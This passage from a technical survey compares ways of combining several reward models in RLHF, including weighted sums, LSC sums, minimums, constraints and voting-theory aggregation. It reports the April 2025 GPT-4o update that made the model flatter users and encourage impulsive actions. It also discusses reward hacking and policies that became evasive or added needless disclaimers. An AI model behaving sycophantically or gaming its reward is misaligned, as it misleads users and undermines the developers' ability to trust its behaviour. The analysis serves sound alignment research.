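Kim and colleagues instead ask how few policies a developer needs to serve every possible weighting. Their method, PALM (short for Portfolio of Aligned LLMs and unrelated to Google's PaLM), first lays out a grid of weightings, with points closer together where a weight is small, because a small change there is proportionally large. It then trains policies only at the points where they are needed.

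The algorithm can skip some training runs because the best achievable value of the objective is convex in the weights. For a fixed policy, the weighted objective is linear in the weights, and the best value at each weighting is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies. Halfway between two weightings, the best value therefore can't exceed the average of the best values at those two. For example, if the best value is 8 with all the weight on one reward and 6 with all the weight on the other, it is at most 7 at equal weights. If an existing policy already reaches 6.9 there, a new one could gain at most 0.1, so the algorithm doesn't train it. Finally, the algorithm discards policies that the others make redundant.

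On the HelpSteer dataset, with four reward dimensions, the grid had 14,911 weightings. PALM trained 11 or 12 policies, depending on the random seed, and kept five. In a mathematics task with two rewards, brevity and helpfulness, the grid had 13 points and PALM avoided just 20% of the training runs. PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the best value at unseen weightings than same-sized portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weights, but finding them took more training runs.

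The method guarantees that for any weights, some policy in the portfolio comes within a chosen tolerance of the best weighted sum. But two policies with nearly equal weighted sums can give very different answers, so a user may care which one they get even when the difference in their sums is within the tolerance. The guarantee also takes the reward models as given.

### What equal weights mean

The most practical objection to weighted sums is that the weights have meaning only relative to the units of the rewards. Bradley-Terry rewards appear to share a unit, the log-odds of preference, but it reflects only how consistently people choose. Suppose raters agree 95% of the time on which of two typical responses is less harmful, but only 65% of the time on which is more helpful. Well-fitted reward models would give a gap of 2.94 for harmlessness and 0.62 for helpfulness. With equal weights, the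 harmlessness difference counts nearly five times as much, even though no one chose that ratio.

Training details also change the scale. The Bradley-Terry loss can keep falling after a reward model ranks a pair correctly if the gap between the two scores widens, so a model trained for longer on clear-cut pairs may produce larger gaps than one stopped early. A developer can correct for this by rescaling each reward model until its predicted probabilities match held-out preferences. Score differences can then be read as log-odds again, but rescaling doesn't determine how much each property matters.

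Another common remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation across the base policy's responses. But if almost all of those responses are harmless, the harmlessness scores barely vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large ones. The standard deviation also changes as the policy learns, whether the developer measures it once or recomputes it within each GRPO group.

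Overlapping rewards also distort the balance. If a developer gives equal weights to helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness, but the first two scores nearly always rise and fall together, those two act almost as a single property with two thirds of the weight, while harmlessness has only one third. HelpSteer's full set had 19 reward dimensions, and Kim and colleagues chose four that overlapped little.

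Supporters of weighted sums can accept all of this. Any method of combining rewards involves a choice about how much of one property to give up for another, and a weighted sum at least makes that choice visible in a few weights. Those weights are specific to the reward models being combined, though, so developers have to check them against the trained policy's behaviour and revisit them whenever a reward model changes. The people whose preferences went into the rewards may also disagree about the right weights, and rescaling the rewards cannot resolve that disagreement.

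### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure involved the balance between reward signals in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

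OpenAI's first, short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI on 2 May 2025, gives a fuller explanation. It describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and states that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

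A weighted sum can behave this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the feedback reward scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. The primary reward's weight is fixed at 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. With a feedback weight of 0.2, training still favours the honest reply by a factor of 55. With a feedback weight of 0.5, it favours the flattering reply by a factor of 148. The preference reverses at a feedback weight of one third, a value that depends on the units of the two scores.

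OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI went ahead. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would probably do well on that measure.

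OpenAI did not publish a full list of the signals, their weights before or after the update, or the formula that combines them, so outsiders can't confirm that the formula was a weighted sum. It gave no reward scores for flattering and ordinary replies. It also didn't report retraining the same update without the thumbs data, a test that would have shown how much that signal mattered compared with the other changes. OpenAI, which had access to the evidence, called its explanation an early assessment, and the explanation remains plausible.

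## The case for requiring a good score on every property

In a weighted sum, enough of one property can make up for any shortfall in another. An answer about wild mushrooms that calls a poisonous species edible can still outscore other answers if it is clear and friendly enough. If some properties are essential, the developer needs a rule that prevents a high score on one property from making up for failure on another.

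### Adding LSC rewards

Wang and colleagues derive such a rule by extending the argument for the LSC transformation, in which training aims for responses that a judge would call good. With $d$ properties, let $G_i = 1$ if the response is good on property $i$, meaning that a judge prefers it to a reference response on that property. The goal is now to produce what the base policy would write, given that the response is good on every property. By the same steps as before, the training reward must be the logarithm of the probability that every $G_i$ equals 1.

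The reward models give only the separate probabilities, $p_i = \sigma(r_i - r_{i,\text{ref}})$, and these don't determine the probability that all the judgements are favourable together. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on different properties are independent. The joint probability is then the product of the separate ones, and its logarithm is a sum:

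$$u(x,y) = \log \prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_{i,\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

This is the plain sum of the LSC rewards. The assumption applies only to judgements of one fixed response, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still be related across responses, as they are wherever the two goals conflict.

In the paper's example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties. Another beats it with probability 0.45 on the first property and 0.99 on the second.

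| | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards, measured from the reference | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Training on the sum of raw rewards favours neither response at any $\beta$. Training on the LSC sum favours the first by a factor of 1.8 at $\beta = 1$ and about 395 at $\beta = 0.1$.

The difference comes from the slope of the LSC curve, which is $1 - p_i$. For the second response, the slope is 0.55 on the weak property and 0.01 on the strong one, so a small gain on the weak property counts 55 times as much as the same gain on the strong one. Far below the references, though, every slope is close to 1 and the LSC sum behaves like an ordinary sum. A response 5 points below the reference on both properties gets almost the same total as one that is 7 below on the first and 3 below on the second.

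The formula has no weights, but the references have a similar effect. If two raw rewards are both 1 and their references are 0 and 2, the slopes of the transformed rewards are 0.27 and 0.73, so raising a property's reference makes improvements on that property count for more. Wang and colleagues see no clear motivation for adding weights as well. The earlier interpretation of $1/\beta$ as a number of judges provides a possible motivation, since doubling the weight on harmlessness amounts to requiring two independent judges to approve the response on that property.

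The sigmoid doesn't correct a reward model whose scores are on the wrong scale. If the gaps between scores are twice as large as they should be, a response that should be 2 points below the reference counts as 4 points below.

### When the judgements are linked

The judgments are probably not independent when one person makes them all. A strict rater may fail a response on every property, and a reader who takes a remark as sarcasm may find it both less helpful and more hurtful. However the judgments are related, the probability that a response is good on every property is at most the smallest $p_i$ and at least $\sum_i p_i - (d - 1)$, or zero if that is negative.

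| Probabilities of being good | Lowest joint probability | If independent | Highest joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 on each of ten properties | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 on one property, 0.99 on nine | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

In the paper's example, dependence between properties can't change the order of the responses. At $\beta = 1$, the factor in favour of the first response stays between about 1.8 and 2.0. The independence assumption matters much more with ten properties. Under independence, the last response in the table ranks ahead of the one above it, 0.46 to 0.35. But the lower-ranked response, which scores 0.9 on all ten properties, could be good on everything up to 90% of the time if raters who like a response on one property tend to like it on all of them.

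Overlapping properties are an extreme case. If raters make the same judgement when asked about "helpful" and "correct", and approve with probability $p$, the true joint probability is $p$, but the formula gives $p^2$. A weighted sum double counts in the same way. A developer can check for double counting by having each rater judge a response on every property, then comparing the share who approve on all of them with the product of the separate shares.

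### The minimum and the geometric mean

The highest joint probability in the table is the smallest $p_i$, so a developer who assumes that the judgements agree as far as possible would rank responses by their lowest centred reward. The minimum and the LSC sum therefore correspond to different assumptions about how the judgements are linked.

If the scores are the probabilities $p_i$, the logarithm of their *geometric mean* is the LSC sum divided by $d$, so the two rules rank responses identically and best-of-$k$ selects the same response under either. In training, however, the rules behave differently. The geometric mean $M$ stays between 0 and 1, and its slope with respect to raw reward $i$ is $M(1-p_i)/d$. When one score is close to zero, $M$ is too, and the policy gets little credit for improving any property, whereas the LSC sum keeps its slope.

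A smooth version of the minimum is

$$u = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \sum_{i=1}^{d} e^{-\kappa r_i},$$

which has nearly the same form as Hahami and colleagues' formula for an ensemble, applied to different properties instead of different models of one property. As $\kappa$ grows, it approaches the ordinary minimum. The table applies each rule to three responses, with both rewards measured from their references.

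| Rule | 0 and 5 | 2 and 2 | 1.9 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw rewards | 5 | 4 | 7.9 |
| LSC sum | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| Geometric mean of the sigmoids | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Smooth minimum, κ = 1 | −0.01 | 1.31 | 1.88 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |

Every rule except the raw sum ranks the balanced second response above the lopsided first one. Only the strict minimum also ranks it above the third, because under that rule a loss of 0.1 on the worse property outweighs a gain of 4 on the other. That ranking is hard to defend when the reward models' errors are much larger than 0.1.

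Gao and colleagues also tested a smooth minimum in their drug-design experiments, where the geometric mean did much better than the ordinary mean. They used it in the variant that standardises each property within its group, and it raised the success rate from 9.5% to 37.3%, or to 47.0% with the scores on a common scale. On a stricter measure, which counts a molecule only if every property reaches its absolute target, the two rules did about equally well, at 25.1% and 25.0%, compared with 14.4% before reinforcement learning.

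The choice between the two rules made little difference, as long as the rule wasn't the ordinary mean. But the same software computed both the training rewards and the final scores, so the experiment couldn't detect molecules that scored well only because of errors in the software. Learned preference rewards carry the same risk, and their reference values are harder to set than a chemist's thresholds.

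### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

Wang and colleagues tested the LSC sum on dialogue. They fine-tuned two T5-base networks of 220 million parameters as reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on comparisons published by Anthropic. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. Because the two goals conflict, they took the training prompts only from the helpfulness data. They compared the LSC sum with a weighted sum of raw rewards, $w\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harm}}$, for which they tried values of $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best.

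They compared the two methods with best-of-$k$, for $k$ up to 191, and with PPO. Transforming a single reward can't change which response best-of-$k$ selects, so any difference there must come from how the rewards combine. The best raw weighting for best-of-$k$ was 0.5, so they treated the properties alike and set both references at the base policy's median. In PPO the best weighting was 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. Both helpfulness references are lower than the 85th percentile they used for helpfulness alone, because a policy with two conflicting goals takes longer to reach the flat part of the curves.

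The LSC sum did better in both settings. Its responses tended to score similarly on the two properties, while the weighted sum more often produced a high score on one and a low score on the other. Best-of-191 keeps the policy within a KL divergence of about 4.3 from the base policy, too close for much reward hacking. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the gain from the LSC sum in best-of-191, and in PPO at low KL divergence, mainly to requiring both properties. At higher divergence, the weighted sum deteriorated and the gap became much wider, which they attribute to reward hacking.

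The paper's measure of success favoured its method. A response succeeded if a larger judge model scored it above the base policy's median on both properties. The LSC sum has nearly the same target. When both references are at the median, it is the logarithm of the estimated probability that a judge would prefer the response to a median one on both properties. A weighted sum is designed to accept a small loss on one property for a large gain on the other, but the measure counts every such trade as a failure.

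The experiment therefore shows that the LSC sum does what it was designed to do, but not that people would like the resulting responses better overall. Testing that would require a judge who weighed each response as a whole. The judge model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. However, the experiment may have understated the LSC sum's advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose the baseline's weight by its score on the final measure and think their own references were probably not the best available. Both the policy and the reward models are now several generations old.

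### Steeper penalties for low scores

The slope of the LSC curve never exceeds 1, however bad the response. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, propose a steeper penalty. The first version of the paper appeared in January 2025. They take the shape from the *Inada conditions* in economics, which describe someone for whom each extra loaf of bread adds less than the last, while the first crumb, to a starving person, is worth an unlimited amount. Their preferred reward is

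$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \log(1 + r - \tau) & \text{if } r > \tau, \\ b\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau, \end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\tau$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 2.

The slope at low scores is fixed at 2, not unlimited as the name suggests. Above the threshold, the reward keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The threshold is the same for every prompt, so it has the weakness of any fixed reference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the curve only to the harmlessness reward and added the helpfulness reward untransformed.

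They trained one Gemma 2B policy on this reward and another on the unweighted sum of the two raw rewards, then had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model compare their answers. The judge rated 55% of the harmlessness comparisons as ties, and the policy trained on this reward won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties. In the printed examples, the policy trained on the unweighted sum added a medical disclaimer to a chat about food and culture, and ended other answers with smileys and by saying it hoped it had helped. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard these behaviors as hacking of one reward or the other.

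The appendix gives reason to doubt that the curve caused the improvement. Some runs there set $b = 1$ and replace the logarithm with a straight line, which reduces the formula to $r - \tau$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the ideal solution, yet one of these runs, with $\tau = -3$ and the formula applied to helpfulness, also won 75% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Four similar runs won between 47% and 67% on harmlessness. A constant can affect early training, while the critic is still learning, but the spread looks more like ordinary variation between runs.

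The team also chose its setting because it did best of 24 on validation prompts. Testing it on new prompts doesn't correct for luck in the training run, because the trained model is the same. The result for another setting, which kept the logarithm but used a slope of 1, is hard to reconcile with the theory. That setting gives harmlessness no more weight than the plain sum does at any score, so it should have made the policy less cautious. Instead, the policy became evasive and won only 7% of comparisons on helpfulness. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the steeper penalty helped.

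### Setting a limit and learning the weight

A developer can also state the level a property must reach and let training find the weight. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this with a *cost model*, trained on comparisons of which response is more harmful. Writing $c$ for the cost and $L$ for the limit, the problem is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le L.$$

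The algorithm trains the policy on $r - \lambda c$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as it goes. $\lambda$ rises when a moving average of recent costs is above the limit and falls when it is below, though never below zero. The algorithm also divides by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't inflate the updates. At $\lambda = 9$, cost has 90% of the weight and helpfulness 10%.

Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and has a cost of 1, response B scores 0 on both, and the base policy produces each half the time. At $\beta = 1$ and with no limit on cost, the ideal policy gives A 88% of the time. If the average cost must not exceed 0.1, A's share has to fall to 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9 against B. The weight on cost, $\lambda$, must then satisfy $e^{2-\lambda} = 1/9$, so $\lambda \approx 4.2$. If the developer retrains the helpfulness model and its scores double, $\lambda$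 rises to about 6.2 and A's share stays at 10%. If the weight had been fixed at 4.2, A's share would have risen to 45%.

Comparisons alone don't determine the zero point of the cost, so a limit on the cost has no meaning until the developer sets that zero point, for example with labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe.

For any given $\lambda$, the policy is trained on a weighted sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this for many properties, where the developer chooses the weights for some and the multipliers for those with a required level are learned. Under the convexity argument of the previous section, a limit on an average therefore leads to a policy that the right fixed weights would also have produced, but the developer doesn't have to search for those weights.

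Some methods avoid adjusting the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit. In the example, any penalty above 4.2 per unit of excess would hold A's share at 10%, so the developer only needs to choose a value that is large enough.

Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints in 2023 to stop rewards from rising too far. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements their method for a single reward model. The team first trained policies without a KL penalty and compared the rising reward with a more trusted model's scores to find the level beyond which the reward was no longer a good guide. They then trained new policies to reach that level and stay there, using a multiplier between −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues point out that finding this level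 requires access to the ground truth, which developers usually lack.

The evidence for constrained training mostly concerns whether it makes models safer, not whether it beats a well-chosen weighted sum. *BeaverTails* (2023) found that Safe RLHF shifted the costs of Alpaca-7B's responses downward on prompts designed to provoke harm. But a cost model assigned those costs, and training had pushed down the same kind of score. Alpaca-7B is also long obsolete. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images. It claims the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods compared across five benchmarks, and a significant improvement over ordinary RLHF. The best balance depends on how much helpfulness is worth losing for safety, and the limit was supposed to settle that judgement.

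### Every response or the average

A limit on average cost allows individual responses to be harmful. In the example above, one answer in ten is harmful and the policy still meets the limit. If costs can be negative, very safe responses can also offset dangerous ones, since nine responses at −1 and one at 9 average zero. The average usually covers prompts too, so a policy could meet the same limit by always giving the harmful answer on a tenth of prompts.

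*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from the stricter requirement that every possible response have a cost below zero. It describes the resulting problem as hard to solve with neural networks, which is why earlier work limited the average cost instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that go further. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs.

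The LSC sum scores each response separately. In the earlier weight-loss example, the crash diet scored 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the refusal scored the reverse. Cautious advice that scored 4 on both was not the best response under any weighted sum. The ideal policies below assume a reference of 5 for each property, $\beta = 1$ and a uniform base policy.

| Training reward | Crash diet | Refusal | Cautious advice |
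|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw rewards | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| LSC sum | 8% | 8% | 84% |

Requiring an average harmlessness of at least 5 would not have helped. An even mixture of crash diets and refusals meets that requirement exactly, while a policy that always gave cautious advice would fail it. The LSC sum doesn't guarantee a harmless response either, since 8% of users still get the crash diet, though that share becomes negligible at $\beta = 0.1$.

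Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a blunter rule to combine scores from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. If a prompt was marked as a safety risk, or the response's safety score fell below a threshold, the training reward was the safety score. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. A high helpfulness score therefore could not make up for a low safety score. On prompts not marked as a risk, a response that met the threshold gained nothing from extra caution. Helpfulness comparisons made up a tenth of the safety model's training mixture, which gave it some basis for preferring a helpful safe response to an unhelpful one.

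Switching between scores can make the reward jump. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and an unhelpful response's safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16 while its helpfulness score stays at 0.05. The reward switches from the safety score to the helpfulness score and drops from 0.14 to 0.05, so training discourages the improvement in safety. Developers use a similar gate when they reward brevity only if the answer is correct.

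### A veto for the least reliable reward

Requiring a good score on every property also means that one bad reward model can make a good response very unlikely. Suppose a developer adds a reward model for tidy formatting, and it mistakenly scores an excellent answer 10 points below the reference. At $\beta = 1$, the LSC sum cuts that answer's odds by a factor of about 11,000 compared with the same answer scored at the reference. Raising its helpfulness from the reference to perfection only doubles the odds. Under a sum of raw rewards, another 10 points of helpfulness would cancel the error.

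The risk of rejecting a good response grows with the number of properties. If ten reward models each reject 5% of good responses, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of good responses pass all ten.

In one result in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' appendix, the harmlessness reward appears to override helpfulness. When they raised the harmlessness threshold to 5 and kept the slope at 2, the policy won only 9% of comparisons on helpfulness. A steeper slope of 3 at the same threshold should have made the problem worse, but the win rate rose back to 57%. The runs vary too much to show how often one reward crowds out another in practice.

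A supporter of the LSC sum can reply that good formatting should not have been required, because it isn't essential. Developers can require only the few properties that a response must have and put the rest in a weighted sum. Lowering the formatting reference by 8 points would also help, because the mistaken score would then lower the sum by about 2 points instead of 10. Averaging several reward models for the same property before applying the transformation would reduce the errors, and Wang and colleagues consider this compatible with their method.

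The developer can also allow for the chance that a reward model is wrong by replacing $p_i$ with $0.1 + 0.9\,p_i$. No single property can then lower the training reward by more than $\log 10$, or about 2.3. This limit also applies when a response really did fail, so the method is better suited to formatting than to safety.

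## The case for treating combination as a choice between people's preferences

Every rule so far combines existing reward models. But developers usually train even a single reward model, such as one for helpfulness, on comparisons from many people. Because the model gives each response one score, it combines those people's preferences, even if no one chose a rule for doing so.

Suppose 60% of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.405 higher than B. Policy training then favours A, overwhelmingly if $\beta$ is small, even though A's average value is 0.6 and B's is 2.0. No strictly increasing transformation of the reward can put B ahead.

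If the minority valued B at 1 instead of 5, the comparisons would be the same, but A would have the higher average value, 0.6 against 0.4. A developer who sees only the comparisons can't tell the two populations apart. Supporters of this view conclude that developers should decide openly whose preferences count and by how much, and collect the data that decision requires.

### What pooled comparisons measure

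Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory. For a response $a$ among $m$ responses,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a \succ b),$$

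where $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of comparisons with $b$ that $a$ wins, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself.

The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give any response any score. At the best fit, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a \succ b) = m\,\mathrm{BC}(a).$$

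The left side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
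| A | (50%) | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | (50%) | 100% | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | (50%) | 0.30 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to both alternatives, but the reward model ranks B first and predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would have ranked first. So how the model ranks two responses depends on which other responses the developer happened to include.

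Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a weakness of the Borda count long known to voting theorists. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.43 and A would win. A contractor who judges a few isolated pairs has little chance to plan this, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public product might be able to.

Another way to compute the Borda count is to convert each person's values into ranks and average the ranks across people. A very strong preference then counts only to the extent that it moves a response up that person's ranking. This limits the influence of a few people with extreme views, but it also discounts a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a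 US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Poorer students then miss information they need to afford college, while most users are only spared a little reading.

Pooling does less harm when the disagreement is random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Careless rating might produce deviations like these, but the college example doesn't fit because the disagreement there varies with income.

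### Voting axioms

Another way to judge a method of combining preferences is to check it against basic requirements, or axioms, from voting theory. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on two. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, the method ranks $a$ above $b$. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method returns that ranking.

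In the three-response example, majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. The Borda count gives B, A, C, which violates pairwise majority consistency. The Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality, because if everyone prefers one response to another, the first does at least as well as the second against every alternative.

Ge and colleagues prove that even Pareto optimality can fail when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features of the response. This can happen with the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses, even if each person ranks all the responses. In their proof, everyone prefers one response to another with almost the same features. A linear reward must give the two nearly equal scores, so ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. Minimizing the loss therefore reverses this unanimous preference in order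 to better fit pairs with larger reward gaps.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. A real reward model is linear only in its final layer, and training also changes the features below it. Still, two medical answers that differ by one digit in the dose may have very similar features, even though everyone would prefer the correct one.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It gives each response a point for every other response it beats by a majority. It then fills the ranking from the top down, giving each position to the highest-scoring remaining response that a linear reward could place there without overriding a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model. But axioms about rankings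 don't determine the size of the gaps between rewards. Policy training depends on those gaps, so a developer who adopts such a rule still has to choose them.

### How much average welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage to average welfare. It assumes that each person assigns each response a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on those values multiplied by a constant $s$, which is the same for everyone. (The paper writes this constant as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.) A method's *distortion* is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data.

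Randomness in people's choices helps here, because people who care little choose almost at random while people who care a lot choose consistently. If the people in the opening example chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, using their values as rewards, the 60% would pick A 73% of the time and the 40% would pick B 99.3% of the time. A would win only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly rank B first.

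But the sigmoid flattens out, so comparisons understate strong preferences. If each person gives only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

They suggest a value for $s$ by supposing that someone picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, which gives $s \approx 4.6$ and a bound of 2.34.

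To see where the loss comes from, suppose 2.3% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. At $s = 4.6$, the minority's near-certain choices balance the majority's almost random ones, so every comparison splits 50/50. The minority's favourite has an average value of 0.023, compared with about 0.0098 for every other response, but it can't be identified from the pooled data.

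*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses the win rates between pairs of responses, rather than a score for each response, and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time on average. Ordinary RLHF without a KL constraint has a distortion of at most the square of the bound, or 5.5 at $s = 4.6$. With a limit on the KL divergence from the base policy, its distortion can grow exponentially with $s$.

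The exponential case requires an unusual mismatch in which one response dominates the comparison data but the base policy almost never produces it. The reward model then fits comparisons involving that response well but misranks the two responses the policy has to choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the base policy itself. The results also treat one prompt at a time and assume the worst possible population, so 2.34 and 5.5 are worst-case limits rather than estimates of what users lose.

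### Separate rewards for separate groups

If developers know which group each rater belongs to, they can train a reward model for each group and choose how to combine the models' rewards. Suppose the opening example also has a compromise response, which the larger group values at 0.5 and the smaller group at 2.

| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Borda count | Average value | Worst-off group's value |
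|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Pooling the comparisons selects A, averaging the groups' rewards selects B, and maximising the worst-off group's reward selects the compromise. All three methods use the same data, so the differences come from value judgements.

Averaging assumes that a large enough gain for some people makes up for a loss to others. It also requires deciding whether to count each person or each group equally. If two groups count equally and one has 1% of users, each person in that group has 99 times the influence of each person in the other. Using the worst-off group's reward assumes that no gain to anyone else can make up for a loss to that group. Pooling comparisons assumes that everyone's vote should count equally, however much they have at stake.

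A developer can also choose a point between the average and the minimum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a formula of this kind that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. For $N$ groups with rewards $r_g$, the combined reward is

$$u = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_g}\Big).$$

With $\alpha = -1/\beta$, this is Hahami and colleagues' ensemble formula applied to groups of people, so an $\alpha$ near zero gives the average and a very negative $\alpha$ gives the minimum.

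Srewa and colleagues replace the fixed $\alpha$ with weights that change during training. They keep a running score $h_g$ of how well the model has served each group, adding 80% of the old score to 20% of the group's latest average reward. Each group's weight is proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$. If two groups have scores of 0.6 and 0.7, the group with the lower score gets 73% of the weight. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method switches back to a plain average. This weighting reflects a value judgement that people whom the model has served badly so far have a stronger claim on the next update.

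They tested this on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. Each model predicted how different countries or demographic groups would answer survey questions. In the best case, the worst-served group's score was 28% higher than with averaging, and in most settings overall alignment was higher than with the minimum. However, the final scores compare the policy with the same predictions of group opinion that supplied the training rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that people in those groups would notice a better assistant.

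Some conflicts disappear if different people can get different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that ignores the user's type averages a value of 0.5, while one that uses it can average 1. The paper's method extends Nash learning's guarantee to every named group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

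Personalising responses doesn't settle every conflict between people's preferences. Eight friends travelling together need a single plan, and people who have never used a chatbot may still care whether chatbots help others harass them.

### An experiment on rater disagreement

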